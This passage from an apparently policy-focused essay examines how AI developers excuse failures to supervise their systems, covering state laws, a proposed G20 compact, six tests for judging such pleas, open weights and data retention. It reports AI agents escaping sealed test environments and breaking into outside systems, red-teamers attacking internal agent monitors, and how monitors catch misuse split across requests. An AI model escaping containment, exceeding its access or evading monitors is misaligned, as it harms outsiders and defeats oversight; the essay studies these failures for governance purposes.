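Anthropic had been speeding up while its chief executive, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Critics may see this as hypocrisy, and defenders may see it as the trap Amodei described. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing how large Anthropic's lead is and what it would lose by delaying. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

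On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatures suggest that Anthropic has yet to persuade many informed people that stopping alone would not make the world safer, though they do not settle whether it would.

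### What the law adds

A law can weaken the competition argument by binding rivals at the same time. Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest developers of advanced AI.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
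| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to be able to supervise a system before using or releasing it. The wording of California's law comes close, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Developers must explain how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, but a developer could comply by accurately describing weak supervision. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final RAISE Act left out that ban.

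California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has no binding rules on internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves a similar purpose, covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight.

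The audits in Illinois could do more, because auditors may see what the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims using confidential records and interviews with staff. They say that the two highest levels of assurance they describe are not yet feasible, and that only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. Audits might still show whether one developer is more careful than another.

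Courts may be less willing than developers to treat rivals' conduct as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse its lack of a monitor by showing that its rivals had none either.

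### The proposal for a G20 agreement

State laws do not bind Chinese developers, whose progress is a common reason for refusing to slow down. In November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In 2027 the UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office says he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

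A slowdown is politically difficult. Trump had already rejected one, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei wants democracies to restrict China's access to advanced chips while also seeking its cooperation. The *New Indian Express* contrasts this with the race model's finding that a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. If that finding holds, giving China evidence about dangerous incidents may do more to bring about an agreement than export controls.

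Verification is the other obstacle. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. A limit on the speed of AI progress has the same problem, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. A supervision standard might be easier to check if countries let inspectors in. Inspectors could plant faults to see whether a company's monitors catch them, and order a test run stopped to see how long that takes.

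Even if the G20 agrees a compact in 2027, it will come too late for systems released before then. Until there is a compact, each developer can say on what terms it would stop. A developer that has never done so has a weak case for blaming its rivals when it goes ahead.

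## Telling a principled exemption from an evasive one

A developer's claim that it could not check its system is a better defence if it made the checks that were available. Similarly, a restaurant that served bad fish has a good defence if the fish passed every check a kitchen can make, but not if the restaurant never bought a thermometer. The arguments about the five views suggest six tests for telling good defences from bad ones.

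### Six tests

No court or regulator uses these tests as a set. The evidence, scope and expiry tests follow from the principle that ought implies can, because they concern only whether a developer's inability is real, what it covers and how long it lasts. The origin, substitutes and consistency tests need further moral premises, so they are easier to dispute.

*Evidence* means that the developer shows its inability instead of just asserting it. It can let outsiders try to defeat its monitors, and METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. An honest developer may be unable to publish such results because they would help attackers, but it can show them in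 confidence to an evaluator or a regulator. The test should therefore require proof only to somebody independent.

A principled exemption is limited in *scope* to the task that the developer cannot do. The developer still owes any part of the work that does some good on its own. A company that cannot read 5,000 changes, for example, can still read the riskiest 500. Some tasks are worthless unless finished, and movers who cannot get a piano to the fourth floor have no duty to leave it on the second. Partial checks of software are usually worthwhile because each fault a reviewer finds is one fewer to do damage, although reading half of a single change may reveal nothing.

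*Expiry* means that a developer's plea of inability lapses when verification methods improve. It doesn't lapse at once, because a reasonable developer would need some time to test a new method, and a hastily installed monitor may block good work or miss what the old one caught. The developer can set a review date when it makes the plea, so that it doesn't keep repeating the plea after it stops being true. An inability that follows from a mathematical theorem never expires, but few pleas rest on one.

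The *origin* test is whether the developer made itself unable for its own advantage. If such an inability excused developers from a duty, they would have a reason to remain unable to verify their systems. But some chosen inabilities are good. Banks fit safes with time locks that their own staff cannot override, which benefits both the bank and the staff because robbers have less reason to threaten them. A plea should fail this test only if the developer gains at the expense of people who neither benefit nor agree. This is probably the most contestable of the six tests, because motives are often mixed and some philosophers think that how an inability arose affects only blame, not what someone owes now.

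*Substitutes* are the duties a developer takes on in place of the one it cannot fulfil: limiting what the system can affect, keeping records, disclosing what nobody has checked, and compensating the people the system harms. Even a developer with a real inability has these duties, because it created the risk by using or releasing its system. A bystander who cannot swim owes nothing to a drowned man's family because he did not put the man in the water. Compensation is the disputed duty, since anyone who thinks that liability requires fault will say that a careful developer owes an explanation but no money.

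*Consistency* means that the plea agrees with what the developer tells its customers. If a company advertises that an engineer reviews every change, then tells a court that such review was impossible, it has misled either its customers or the court. A developer can, however, truthfully advertise 99% accuracy and also say that it could not have caught a particular error. A developer that fails this test may still have been unable to check, but it must also answer for the deception, and outsiders have less reason to believe the rest of its plea.

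### "Nobody could have foreseen it"

This plea can succeed for a new kind of failure, but it is much weaker for agents that get out of a test and attack outsiders. METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, almost 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The developers also ran these tests in environments that were supposed to be sealed, which suggests they thought something might get out. That evidence doesn't depend on published warnings, which a defender could dismiss as so numerous that one of them will match any accident.

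Developers also cannot claim for long that such failures were unforeseeable. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape from a test environment, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. A developer whose agents escape now can say at most that it did not foresee their exact route. That may reduce its blame, but it doesn't explain a failure to monitor the agents.

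### "The AI went rogue"

TechRadar reports that Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, calls the "rogue" label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". The label can be fair, since some agents did break their instructions, but when a company uses it as an excuse, it shifts responsibility from the company to the agent.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay about predictions of AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Others think the agents' behaviour reveals something more like independent aims. The developer's duty does not depend on who is right. Independent aims would not excuse the developer, just as a tiger's wish to escape does not excuse the zoo. A developer who believes its agents have such aims has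 more reason to check its safeguards.

The plea that an agent went rogue is too broad. A developer may be unable to predict what an agent will try, but it chooses which networks and passwords the agent can access. The word "rogue" still helps investigators decide whether to look for the fault in the model's training or in the barrier around it, though they will usually have to look at both.

### Terms that tell users to check

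Many AI products warn that answers may be wrong and that users should check them. This warning is honest and sometimes sufficient. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract can compare it with the contract. But a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually asks because she cannot work it out herself. If a developer defends itself with the principle that "ought implies can", it must apply the same principle to her, so the warning cannot give her a duty to check an answer that she is unable to check.

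Businesses face a similar problem with clauses requiring human review. An article on the legal site Mondaq points out that such a clause does not establish who reviews the output, what they see, how long they have, or whether they can reject it without penalty. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model produced the answer or which documents it drew on. Even a diligent company that has to explain to an applicant why its software rejected her may therefore lack the records to do so.

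These terms may also conflict with the advertising. If a report would take an analyst five hours to write, and an AI system drafts it in minutes but the draft takes four hours to check properly, the analyst saves about one hour. A developer that advertises a saving of five hours is counting on customers to ignore its own terms. If they do and an error gets through, the reviewer will probably take the blame.

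A developer that wants to rely on users' checks should tell them where errors are most common, link each claim to its source, and give them the records they lack. It should also not market the product for decisions its users cannot check.

### "The evidence is commercially sensitive"

In this case the developer has the evidence but withholds it, so other people cannot verify its claims. Zvi recounts that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was about 100 pages long before Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything in it, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

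A House of Commons committee asked for METR's full report on AI research and development at Anthropic. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, repeating that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for the report again by 11 December.

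Byrne's reply is a good application of the scope test. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the committee has 11 members besides its staff. But the company could let them read the report in a closed room without taking copies. Commercial secrets also lose value as methods change, so Anthropic could set a date for publishing what it now withholds.

An earlier case shows that secrecy can pass the tests. Anthropic made five redactions in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) read the full version and judged that disclosing the passages would do the company some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it later added a reservation about one of them. METR could vouch as an independent reader that these passages mattered little, whereas in the November report it said that the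 missing passages mattered a great deal.

Withholding can also conceal differences between what a company believes and what it publishes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference is small, and the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions.

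### Compliance papers in place of checks

A company may answer doubts about its checks by producing a policy. Mondaq distinguishes three meanings of "control": the stated rule, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. Suppose the company with 5,000 changes a day has a policy that a person approves every change, and its log records 5,000 approvals. The policy and log will satisfy an inspector who asks for nothing else, but dividing the approvals among ten reviewers shows that each approved 500 in an eight-hour day, or one every 58 seconds, compared with one every 24 minutes when each reviewer read 20 a day.

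Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission website, describes how this could get worse. In what it calls *liability laundering*, an automated tool writes a clean compliance report, the company presents it as proof of care, and the regulator's own AI tools confirm it, although nobody has verified the underlying claim. This is a real danger wherever each party checks only the previous party's paperwork, though the piece exaggerates when it treats one law firm's filing of invented citations as conclusive proof that human review fails.

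Policies are still worth having because they assign responsibility and customers can sometimes enforce them. But a test with planted faults is much better evidence that a check works. A company that knows its reviewers have 58 seconds per change also fails on consistency, because it is telling its customers that people review the code.

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and change the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the developer then loses control. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that users can often easily remove the safeguards. *Guardrails for growth*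 (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's approach.

Losing the ability to withdraw a model can do more harm than losing the ability to monitor it. Suppose a fault does $50,000 of harm a month and the developer discovers it after two months. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it and limit the harm to $100,000. If other people have copies that the developer can't withdraw, and the harm continues at the same rate for three years in total, it reaches $1.8 million.

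Yet other people benefit from open models, partly because the developer cannot see how they are used. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines to avoid sending patients' records to anyone. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and that they can help prevent a government from interfering with access to information. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how competition among the many firms that can host the same open model pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Researchers outside the company can also study the model's internal activity, so publication makes the model itself easier to verify, even though it makes the model's use harder to verify.

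Some of the loudest warnings come from companies with closed models, which stand to lose business to cheaper open ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of these concerns are sincere but that commercial motives matter too. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. Hedlin cites AISI, which independently estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Publishing a model that is no better than existing open ones adds little to what attackers can do, but if it matches the best closed models, attackers get those capabilities months earlier and defenders have less time to fix flaws.

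A developer can do little after it publishes a model, so most of its duties come before publication. It should modify the model as an attacker would and test the result. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible at biological and cyber tasks, and METR made recommendations about the method. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained without text about biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore that knowledge, though they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

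As another precaution, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service for some months and publish the weights only if monitoring reveals no serious misuse. Someone other than the developer should judge the results. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own threshold and decides whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more open models, also says companies should release them only after independent risk evaluations. If a modified copy could cause a catastrophe, the developer should keep the weights private, because none of these precautions would be adequate.

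### Promising not to keep customers' data

Some developers promise business customers that they will not keep prompts or answers. A law firm may be unable to use a system without that promise, because it owes its clients confidentiality. Not keeping records also means that they cannot be stolen. But the developer cannot later review what its system did. Anthropic, for example, could not have discovered its models' break-ins if it had deleted its test transcripts.

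Messaging companies have faced a similar choice. With *end-to-end encryption*, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the messaging company cannot read what they send. Defenders argue that journalists and dissidents depend on this, and that criminals and governments would exploit any means of access. Police forces and child protection charities reply that it hides abuse from the company best placed to detect it. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on users' phones for known images of child abuse. It dropped the plan the following year, after security researchers warned that governments could make the system search for other things.

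A company that encrypts messages can still limit harm in other ways. People who receive an abusive message on WhatsApp can report it, which sends the company a copy. In 2020 WhatsApp limited users to passing on a much-forwarded message to one chat at a time, and it reported a 70% fall in the spread of such messages.

AI developers have a weaker case for an exemption than messaging companies do. A messaging company can deliver a message without reading it, but an AI developer's computers normally have to process a customer's text in readable form to answer it. An automated monitor can check the text at the same time and keep only an alert, so a promise not to keep data doesn't justify leaving it unchecked. The developer's own system also helps cause the harm when a customer misuses it, whereas a messaging company only carries what other people write.

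Live monitoring still misses misuse that is visible only over time. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is building malicious software and divides the work into 20 harmless-looking requests. Such a customer is twice as likely as an honest customer to send each request. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests puts the chance of misuse at about 2 in 100,000 each time. One that keeps a record of all 20 doubles the odds 20 times, which raises the chance to about 91% if the requests are independent evidence.

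The monitor could do this without the text, by keeping one running score for each customer and deleting everything else. Privacy advocates can fairly object that a score is also a record, and that at 91% precision about one alert in eleven would fall on an innocent customer, perhaps a law firm with confidential work. The developer could respond to an alert by asking the customer for an explanation or restricting the account, without reading the customer's text.

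Customers who ask a developer to delete their data agree that it won't be able to check how they used the model, but the people a malicious customer might attack have not agreed to this. A promise to delete data can therefore pass the origin test for ordinary office work and fail it for a model that is good at hacking. Before offering the promise, a developer should explain exactly what its monitors read and keep. It should also ask customers to hold their own encrypted records, which they could open after an incident, and withhold the most dangerous abilities from accounts it cannot follow over time.

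### The pleas compared

The verdicts below apply to the pleas as developers usually make them. Better evidence or stronger substitutes could change several of them.

| Plea | Tests it can meet | Tests it fails or may fail | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody could have foreseen it", about agents that escape a test | Scope, if it covers only the exact route | Evidence and expiry | Monitor tests as they run, warn those affected, compensate them |
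| "The AI went rogue" | Origin, if the developer had not weakened its safeguards | Scope | Limit what agents can reach, investigate, answer for the harm |
| "Users should check the output" | Substitutes, in part, because it discloses a risk | Scope, if users cannot check; consistency, if advertising assumes they won't | Identify likely errors, supply sources and records |
| "The evidence is commercially sensitive" | Evidence, if an independent reader can vouch for it | Scope, if the developer also refuses confidential disclosure | Show it in confidence, set a date for publication |
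| "Our policy requires human review" | Substitutes, in part, if the records are accurate | Evidence; consistency, if nobody has time to review | Test the checks with planted faults, release less if they fail |
| "We published the weights, so we cannot watch" | Origin, if the people at risk also benefit | Scope, if the developer skipped tests before release | Test modified versions, get an independent evaluation, withhold weights that could enable a catastrophe |
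| "We promised not to keep the data" | Consistency; origin, for low-risk uses | Scope, if the developer also stops live monitoring | Monitor without storing text, explain the limits, restrict dangerous abilities |
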